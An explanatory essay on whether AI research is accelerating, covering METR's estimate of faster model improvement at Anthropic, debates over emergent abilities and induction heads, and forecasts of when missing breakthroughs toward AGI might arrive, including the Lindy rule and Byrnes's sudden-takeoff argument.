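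In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run for Mythos, which would bring progress forward without changing the long-term pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model. Todd estimated that AI assistance had made overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, too little to explain the result.

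METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided better evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period included the start of reasoning models, so the pace would have doubled after a recent increase.

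METR estimates that Anthropic's models began improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The difference may arise because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

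METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but considered this very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

If the finding is right, the 2024 change in pace came from a new method, reasoning, while the recent one came from more and faster research of every kind, including many small improvements. The recent acceleration would also be hard to see in a count of jumps, because at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic gains only 0.9 years on its previous trend each year.

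Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged, based on METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

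By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own research. AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

Both companies' findings could be correct. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or may have been catching up on the tasks that its index measures. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with a speed-up at one company that others had not yet matched. Each company also has some reason to prefer its own finding. Google's finding makes its models look easier to control, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published its report.

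Epoch AI's public index did not show a second acceleration by September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had the top score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The top score ten months earlier was Gemini 3 Pro's 154, so the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, almost exactly the pace since 2024. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so scores from different dates are slightly hard to compare.

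The index also leaves out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace, but its internal models do not. Better tests may not settle the matter quickly, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in late November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

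## Sudden abilities in language models

A steady rise in an index like Epoch AI's can hide sudden gains on single tasks. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected apparent cases of such gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion did far better.

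Two of the paper's authors also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors. The totals below come from adding up their lists. LaMDA and PaLM are language models from Google.

| How scores changed with model size | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Jumped with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Never better than guessing | 45 | 21% |
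| Other, such as too noisy to judge | 40 | 19% |

About a third of the tasks seemed to show a jump, but companies had trained only a few sizes of each model, which makes jumps hard to tell from gradual improvement. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing with 7 billion parameters but scored well with 70 billion. The larger version took about 66 times as much computation to train. At the average growth rate from 2012 to 2023, roughly fourfold a year, companies would take nearly three years to increase training computation that much. The graph would look the same if the score had risen gradually over that range.

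One of the cases bears on whether AI needs new methods. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance without that change. Its 540-billion-parameter version succeeded where the 62-billion-parameter version had failed, so scaling was enough.

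### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

*p*^*L*.

On a task with ten steps that must all be right, raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 80% raises the score from 0.1% to 11%. A further rise to 95%, which is half as large, raises the score to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% accuracy per step gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

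Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden abilities depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they still required perfect answers but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

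In BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps in ability under at most 5 of 39 scoring rules. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and no credit otherwise. For LaMDA, the jumps under the second rule disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which depends on the probability a model gives to each option.

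Test designers use these two rules very often, so real jumps would also appear mostly under them. The 92% therefore does not mean that 92% of the jumps are artefacts. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore models whose answers were private, including PaLM, and wrote that they were not claiming emergent abilities cannot exist.

The two sides agree on more than a reader would guess from the titles. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probabilities models gave to correct answers were improving while their scores were still near chance. They doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, partly because three tasks still showed them under rules that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that scores under some of these rules, such as those that compare overlapping phrases, also change sharply with small changes in the error rate.

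### When only a complete answer counts

Even if a scoring rule creates the jump, the rule may measure what people care about. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings the result of interest is all-or-nothing. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a program that crashes halfway may be useless. Similarly, the first transatlantic flight had to cover the whole distance. Someone who needs all ten steps of a task done correctly will find a model with an 11% success rate nearly worthless and one with a 60% rate quite useful, although accuracy per step rose by only 15 percentage points.

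The choice of score also determines whether AI Impacts' method would find a discontinuity. If the earlier scores are all zero, the trend is flat, and any improvement equals an unlimited number of years of progress at the previous rate. The same models might show no jump if they were scored on accuracy per step.

The smoother measure is still useful as a warning. A forecaster who knows that accuracy per step has reached 80% and is rising can expect the full score to climb soon. The forecast will be rough because errors at different steps are not independent. A model may correct an earlier mistake, or misread the question and get every step wrong.

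Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, during training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only after the models' loss, their average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

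### Induction heads

The best-studied abrupt change in language models, the formation of induction heads, doesn't depend on a test score. Transformers contain attention heads, components that use earlier text to help predict the next token (a word or part of a word). An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head uses these marks to find what came after "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, the model can use it on names that weren't in its training data.

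*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models is perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower their loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. The models were then giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as near its start (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5), up from less than 1.2 times. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

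Further experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement, at least in small models. One-layer models normally cannot form these heads and never improved much at using earlier text, but they did improve when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small trained models took away much of their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, and some of it comes from only 15 snapshots of a whole training run.

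This shows that learning can be abrupt, but it is weaker evidence that a bigger model will surprise its developers. The jump happened early in each training run, and models of very different sizes ended up with about the same value of 0.4. Comparing only the finished models would have shown no jump, except between one-layer and two-layer models.

### Same size, different results

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much of a jump is due to luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method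 that worked on longer numbers, while others mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that 40% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. The average score rises from 39% to 56%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing a dramatic jump (0.6 × 0.6), a 48% chance of no change and a 16% chance that the larger model does far worse.

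The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not create them. Not everything was gradual either, because no model succeeded until it had a minimum number of layers and attention heads.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, reset part of its final layers and trained it further with 80 different random seeds. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because the model didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is what guessing would achieve. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored about 25% or more. Much of this difference comes from whether the model learned to answer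 multiple-choice questions at all, which is a less interesting ability than knowing the answers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models with ten training runs for each size. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a simple repeated sequence, while some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When the researchers copied attention patterns from just after a jump in performance into the same model just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and each main test used a single example, so the results may not carry over to leading systems.

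### Attempts to predict abilities

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a simple trend that could be extrapolated from the models' loss. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, was noisy, showed no trend or rose along a curve that was hard to extrapolate. Most of these are not sudden abilities, so the 39% is a success rate for one forecasting method and is weak evidence of how often jumps occur. The trends also depended on details of the experiment. For example, scores on one test of common sense went up and down in one group's models but improved regularly in another's.

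Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would first do better than chance on a task. They finetuned weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would. With more examples, even less capable models could beat chance. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples and used it to estimate how capable a model would need to be to beat chance with almost none.

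The method was tested on four tasks that larger models could already do. For MMLU, it worked when the ability appeared at up to 4.3 times the training computation of the models used to make the prediction. The limit was 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. If computation grows about fourfold a year, that is between five months and a year of warning. The method requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it, which is least likely for the abilities that would surprise people most.

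Predictions of induction heads have been more precise. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examined how their timing depends on training settings, including how much text a model sees at once and how often word pairs repeat. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted the timing for individual training runs with identical settings. The warning sign was the formation of the helper head that marks each token with the previous one. In small two-layer models, this head appeared a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the model could copy repeated sequences.

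Howe's forecast intervals, which were 300 steps wide, contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 runs held back for testing. They also worked in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. However, the delay between the warning sign and the ability more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Howe therefore switched to predicting that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the warning sign, and this worked in all five new runs.

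The same warning sign failed in a language designed to produce false alarms. In ten runs, the helper head formed even though the model could not develop the ability, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring a second sign eliminated these false alarms. Howe could choose these signs because researchers already knew how induction heads work. Nobody has a comparable account of most abilities that forecasters care about, such as doing original research.

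### A rate for many tasks, but no date for one

Wei and colleagues' lists also give a rough estimate of how often a new generation of models overcomes earlier failures. Models before PaLM scored near chance on 87 BIG-Bench tasks. With PaLM, performance jumped above chance on 42 of them (48%) and stayed flat on the other 45. The largest version of PaLM used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

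Scaling does not explain all of the progress. On 14 of the 42 tasks, a smaller PaLM model succeeded with slightly less computation than GPT-3 had used, perhaps because of better training data or design changes. The other 28, or 32% of all 87 tasks, may have needed the extra scale. The remaining 45 tasks were probably harder on average, so neither percentage should be applied unchanged to the next model.

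Predicting which tasks would improve would have been much harder. Text-only models unsurprisingly failed at most of the visual reasoning tasks, but Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in the kinds of task on which performance jumped. A forecaster could have expected many new abilities from the next large model and still had little idea whether it would learn a particular one. A steadily rising average across tasks does not show when a model will learn a particular task. Accuracy on the separate steps of that task, or the share of training runs that succeed at it, would be more informative.

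## Forecasts that count the breakthroughs AI still needs

If AGI requires an ability that current language models cannot acquire, however large they become, its arrival depends on when somebody has the necessary idea. Forecasters have tried to estimate this from how often big ideas have appeared in AI in the past. They use much the same history, but their estimates of the chance of this happening in the next five years range from under 4% to about 40%.

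### What might be missing

Continual learning is the usual candidate for a breakthrough that AI still needs. Companies freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. As Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, the model therefore will not remember one conversation in the next. A user who spends an afternoon explaining her business will have to explain it again in the next conversation, unless added software has saved notes.

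Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that training models to imitate people cannot teach them to keep learning. To imitate someone who studies a subject for months, a model would have to reproduce, within one conversation, the changes those months made in the person's brain. Byrnes thinks this is far outside what today's networks can represent, however much text they can take in at once. A company could instead write a program that keeps gathering new examples and retraining the model on them, but the learning would then come from that program rather than from imitation. Byrnes leaves open whether such a program could work.

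*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (last updated October 2026), lists the need for a bigger breakthrough in continual learning as one reason AI progress could disappoint. But it adds that more pretraining and longer conversations might be enough without one.

Tsvi makes a more general version of the sceptical argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written exchange with Abram, another AI safety researcher. Tsvi thinks general intelligence probably takes several separate algorithmic ideas, which somebody has to find because computers don't contain them by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas, so he concludes that forecasters know fairly little about when general intelligence will arrive and should spread their probability over a long period.

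The obvious objection is that language models already do many things that people once thought required general intelligence. Tsvi replies that people rightly concluded that the models are more general than anyone expected, but missed that these tasks also need less general intelligence than anyone expected. He also thinks recent progress came largely from distilling human writing, which is running out. Similarly, if carriages went from one horse to two, four and eight, it would be a mistake to predict that adding more horses would let a carriage pull a skyscraper. Vehicles eventually became that powerful through other means.

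Tsvi thinks most researchers never have one of the necessary ideas, a lucky researcher has one, and only an "epochal genius" has several. He gives less than a 4% chance that what the leading AI companies are doing will lead to AGI by 2030. He says this is based on the history of ideas, but he gives no counts. Abram asked which reference class he had in mind, since in some fields an ordinary engineer makes several large improvements in a career.

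Abram had put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. His main argument was that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop producing gains. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT in November 2022, when it added training on human feedback, and again with reasoning models in September 2024. He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Transformers in the challenge reached roughly GPT-2's level, so he thought the huge amount of data used to train current models might reflect companies' priorities more than a basic limit.

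Abram became less confident when he went through the next few years step by step. At one change of method every two years, people would make only one or two more before AI assistants started to speed up research substantially. Either those would have to be enough, or scaling would have to succeed before the money for it ran short in about 2028. He lowered his estimate to around 30%.

Some of the evidence in that exchange is now out of date. Both men agreed in 2025 that language models did badly on novel problems, and Abram reported that the models' attempts to prove new theorems usually contained a hidden basic logical error. By the end of 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and many other famous conjectures. But proofs of existing conjectures don't directly test Tsvi's explicit predictions. He thought that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many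 concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match their current performance with 300 times less training data.

Other claims about what AI cannot do have failed quickly. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2022 LeCun said no language model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-4 could easily answer a question about this. One commenter on the 2025 exchange thought the real gap was agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, and cited how badly models played Pokémon. Claude Fable 5 has since finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours using only the images on the screen. These examples may be unrepresentative, because people tend to remember the doubts that turned out wrong. Some of these abilities also came with new kinds of reinforcement learning, so scaling alone may not have been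 enough. Still, the examples suggest that the necessary ideas can be much smaller than the ones Tsvi has in mind.

### The Lindy rule

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, uses the Lindy rule to estimate how soon a new paradigm might arrive. The rule follows from assuming that there is nothing special about the present moment.

Suppose a wait will last *T* years in total, and someone looks in at a random moment, *a* years after it began. The fraction of the wait that is over, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. More than *t* years remain if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). So the chance of waiting longer than *t* more years is

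*a* / (*a* + *t*).

This equals one half when *t* = *a*, so the median remaining wait is as long as the wait so far. It equals three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so the wait has a 25% chance of ending within a third of the time it has already lasted.

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the rule gives a median of nine more years for an equally important advance and a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years and the 25% point is a little over five. According to the essay, people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about three to five years, which is close to these 25% points.

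This is a good answer to someone who says that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. It is a weaker answer to someone who says only that AGI is unlikely soon, because a 25% chance of success within three years leaves a 75% chance of failure. The rule also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for an advance as big as the transformer.

### One breakthrough per decade

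A simpler method is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate, independently of each other. If the rate is *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the chance of exactly one is *rt* × e^(−*rt*). With one breakthrough per decade, *r* is 0.1, so over five years

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

chance of at least two = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

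For short periods, assuming a constant rate of breakthroughs gives forecasts very close to those of the Lindy rule with the transformer as the last breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough is 26% within three years, against 25% from the Lindy rule, and 39% within five years, against 36%. The methods differ much more over long periods. The chance of no breakthrough for thirty years is 5% at a constant rate and 23% under the Lindy rule, because the Lindy rule lowers the expected rate of breakthroughs as a drought continues.

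The once-per-decade figure appears in Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025). Greenblatt was assessing Anthropic's prediction that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, which he thought about 6% likely. He was not counting the breakthroughs that AGI still needs. He thought existing trends were too slow for the prediction to come true, so it would probably take a breakthrough big enough to break them. At least for automating software engineering, he wrote, such breakthroughs in AI seemed to come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years".

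Greenblatt does not list the cases behind the figure. More importantly, the figure covers only advances that push progress well above its trend, and he says the trend already includes some substantial advances. An idea that merely kept the trend going would not count towards his rate, but it could still be the one a sceptic thinks is missing. Such ideas should therefore come more often than once a decade. He also suspects that the effects of large breakthroughs are spread out over time as people work out how best to use them, which would make some breakthroughs hard to spot in a trend.

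80,000 Hours estimates that a new "driver" of AI progress, such as reasoning, has recently appeared every one or two years, and an advance as fundamental as the transformer or deep learning about every ten years. It expects at least one new driver by 2030. If drivers arrive at random, on average once every two years, the chance of at least one in four years is 86%.

### The size of the missing piece

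Both methods depend heavily on how big an advance one thinks AGI needs. The table applies the Lindy rule to each of the six landmarks in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, as of 2026. The essay itself uses only the transformer and deep learning.

| An advance as big as | Years since | Median further wait | 25% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | about 70 years | 23 years | 7% |
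| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 20 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 5 years | 24% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 4 years | 16 months | 56% |
| Reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |

The five-year chance varies tenfold between rows, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing one. Khoja and Hiscott thought that an advance about the size of reasoning would probably be enough for continual learning, which puts them in the bottom row. Tsvi's figure of under 4% in five years is lower than any in the table. The Lindy rule gives 4% only for something that last happened 120 years ago. At a rate of one breakthrough per decade, the chance of at least two in five years is 9%, and the chance of at least three is 1.4%. A figure of 4% falls between these, which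 fits his view that general intelligence needs several new ideas.

A forecaster who is unsure how many breakthroughs are missing can average over the possibilities. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that none are missing, a 40% chance that one is, and a 30% chance that two are, each of a size that comes once a decade. The chance that researchers will have everything they need within five years is then

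0.30 + 0.40 × 0.39 + 0.30 × 0.09 ≈ 48%.

More than half of this comes from the possibility that AI needs no further breakthroughs, which experts disagree about. The rate of breakthroughs matters less than it seems, unless the forecaster is already confident that current methods will fail.

The landmarks also come from a list made in hindsight, with nothing between 1967 and 2010. At a constant rate of one landmark per decade, a 43-year gap would have only about a 1.4% chance of occurring. Either the rate was far from constant or the list is incomplete. It probably is incomplete, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, deep learning combined insights from the 1970s and 1980s with far more data and computing power. The essay's list mostly records when ideas began to work, so dating them by when people first had them would fill part of the gap.

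Recent entries have the opposite problem. In 2017 few people could have known how important the transformer would become, partly because its advantage over older designs grew with scale. Somebody may have published an equally important idea in 2024 that nobody has yet tried on a large enough model. If so, the nine-year wait is already over, and the remaining delay is the time people take to notice the idea.

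Past gaps between breakthroughs are a weak test of the Lindy rule. In any completed gap, the remaining wait is longer than the elapsed wait during the first half and shorter during the second. If the rule is tested in every year of the gap, the wait therefore ends before the predicted median about half the time, whether the gap lasted two years or two hundred. This makes the rule always look well calibrated on average, but it can still be badly wrong at a particular moment. In 2009, a year before the list's date for deep learning, it would have given a median of 42 more years. Just after a breakthrough, it predicts the next one too soon. One day into the wait, it gives even odds of another breakthrough by the following day.

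Another gap in the argument is that the next big idea might not be the one AGI needs. If breakthroughs come once a decade and only one in three would help with continual learning, the chance of a useful one within five years is 15%, compared with 39% for a breakthrough of any kind. The one-in-three figure is invented and may be too pessimistic, since researchers aren't searching at random. 80,000 Hours reports that they are working on the biggest known weaknesses, including learning from little data and updating a model after training. Tsvi, however, doubts that the leading companies are working on the ideas that matter.

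### Harder ideas and more researchers

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the time between advances usually stays roughly constant. New ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first, but fields also attract more researchers over time, and this usually offsets the difficulty. The paper adds that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI will soon contribute too. It concludes that the Lindy rule, if anything, overestimates the time until the next paradigm.

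Growth in research could offset the increasing difficulty of breakthroughs. Suppose that every doubling of the total research done on AI produces one breakthrough, so that each one takes twice as much work as the last. If the total doubles every ten years, breakthroughs still arrive once a decade. The research-effort version of Davidson's model works similarly. If AI assistance shortened the doubling time to five years, the chance of a breakthrough within five years would rise from 39% to 63%. If research stopped growing, each breakthrough would take longer than the one before.

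The essay gives no data for its claim that the effects usually cancel. Sherry and Thompson found that the rate of improvement in algorithms has fallen, which is some evidence against the claim, although machine learning is probably further from its theoretical limits.

This dispute doesn't change a five-year forecast very much. Suppose the rate starts at one breakthrough per decade. If the yearly rate grows by 20% a year, the chance of at least one breakthrough in five years is 56%. If it shrinks by the same factor each year, the chance is 28%. This range is much narrower than the one in the table, so being right about the size of the missing advance matters more.

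Even if AI speeds up research, it might not speed up the search for new paradigms by as much. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but that finding concerns well-specified tasks. Tsvi accepts that AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but doubts that it would more than double the pace, because having ten times as much free time wouldn't let researchers produce deep ideas ten times faster. Byrnes similarly expects language models to help the way software libraries and search engines do.

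Abram thinks long delays between having ideas and testing them have held back AI research. A professor's plan for a new kind of AI might take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could do the programming in a few weeks, people could try all the neglected plans, and quick results would help them think of better ones. The history of high-temperature superconductors is mixed evidence for this view. Faster experiments could have shortened the search among oxides, but they would not have helped most of the field, which was studying metals.

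The proofs of 2026 are evidence that AI can contribute more than programming. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by Byrnes, uses the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a simple insight can stay hidden even when incentives are strong. The 2026 proof is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are ordinary research tools, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer. A new learning method is harder to check because its value may become clear only in a large training run.

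Some people who expect AI to speed up research don't expect the higher rate to last. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power available for AI is tripling every year and the workforce is growing quickly, but both will probably run into bottlenecks around 2030 unless AI can sustain the growth. If ideas depend on people and experiments, the yearly chance of a breakthrough should be unusually high until about 2030 and lower afterwards, a pattern that neither the Lindy rule nor a constant rate produces.

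### How long from the idea to AGI?

All these figures are for the arrival of an idea, which somebody then has to turn into a working system. If that takes three years, the idea has to arrive within two years for AGI to arrive within five. The chance of that is only about 18%, both at one breakthrough per decade and by the Lindy rule for the transformer, so allowing three years for development halves the five-year forecast.

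*New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that this delay will be short. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but the essay attributes most of that time to scaling up, and companies now have the data centres. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

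According to the essay, the change is also likely to be gradual, because new paradigms have mostly let scaling continue after old ones stopped turning extra computation into better results. As long as language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk something else. If progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and then scaling will "continue from wherever it left off". So the best forecast would still be the current trend, even if language models turn out not to be enough.

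Recent AI history mostly supports this. AlexNet was only about three years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and reasoning models put Epoch AI's index about one year ahead. But in both cases a replacement arrived in time. Superconductors went 13 years without a new record before researchers found a better class of material, and the essay's argument doesn't guarantee that a good proposal will be available when needed.

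The essay treats spare computing power as a reason a new paradigm would not cause much delay, but having the data centres ready could also make the change less gradual. If a new method learns much more from the same amount of computation, the first company to try it at full scale could go well past the old trend in a single training run.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden rise

*Foom & Doom 1* predicts a very large jump. Byrnes thinks language models will never become AGI and that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered. His evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The same basic design, unchanged, let people invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had not prepared it for any of them.

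Byrnes thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but he expects rapid progress once the new kind of AI does anything impressive. He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in that time. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He also guesses that training a human-level system might need only about as much hardware as a single gaming graphics card.

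Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but that imitation also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look useless next to a language model for most of its development. By the time it could do something new, its designers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. He sees nothing that would slow progress after that point. The system could run faster, grow larger and copy itself, and if its designers got stuck, they could consult 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

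In July 2026, Byrnes added a reply to the argument that a new paradigm would need a long series of improvements because language models did. He thinks that, to the extent that language models needed them, it was because they rely on data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not share this reliance. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from 2026, he still described the next generation of AI as qualitatively different.

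Byrnes concedes that the reference class counts against his view, because technologies that could make a lot of money rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. He lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these are poor comparisons, because few people were looking for a better suitcase, whereas researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying how the brain learns. Byrnes reasonably takes their failure so far as a sign that the problem is hard, but their failure doesn't show that a solution will work almost as soon as someone finds it.

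His scenario resembles the jump in the transatlantic speed record when aeroplanes could first cross the ocean. But people could already see aeroplanes improving before then, and there might be similar warning signs of brain-like AI. A weak early version might learn one narrow kind of task unusually well, and companies would have strong reason to combine it with language models. AlphaZero is also a mixed example. Chess programs were already far better than people when it appeared, so it advanced the record by only about two years.

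### Is AGI especially likely to come as a jump?

In its 2018 review, AI Impacts examined eleven proposed reasons to expect a discontinuity near AGI and found none of them convincing. One, that intelligence might come down to a single algorithm, is essentially Byrnes's argument. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be an exceptionally simple invention and very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. Byrnes argues that intelligence is that simple, but four examples are not much evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

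Several of the other arguments hold that AGI would suddenly increase the world's total intelligence because a company that has built one can run many copies. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Easy copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

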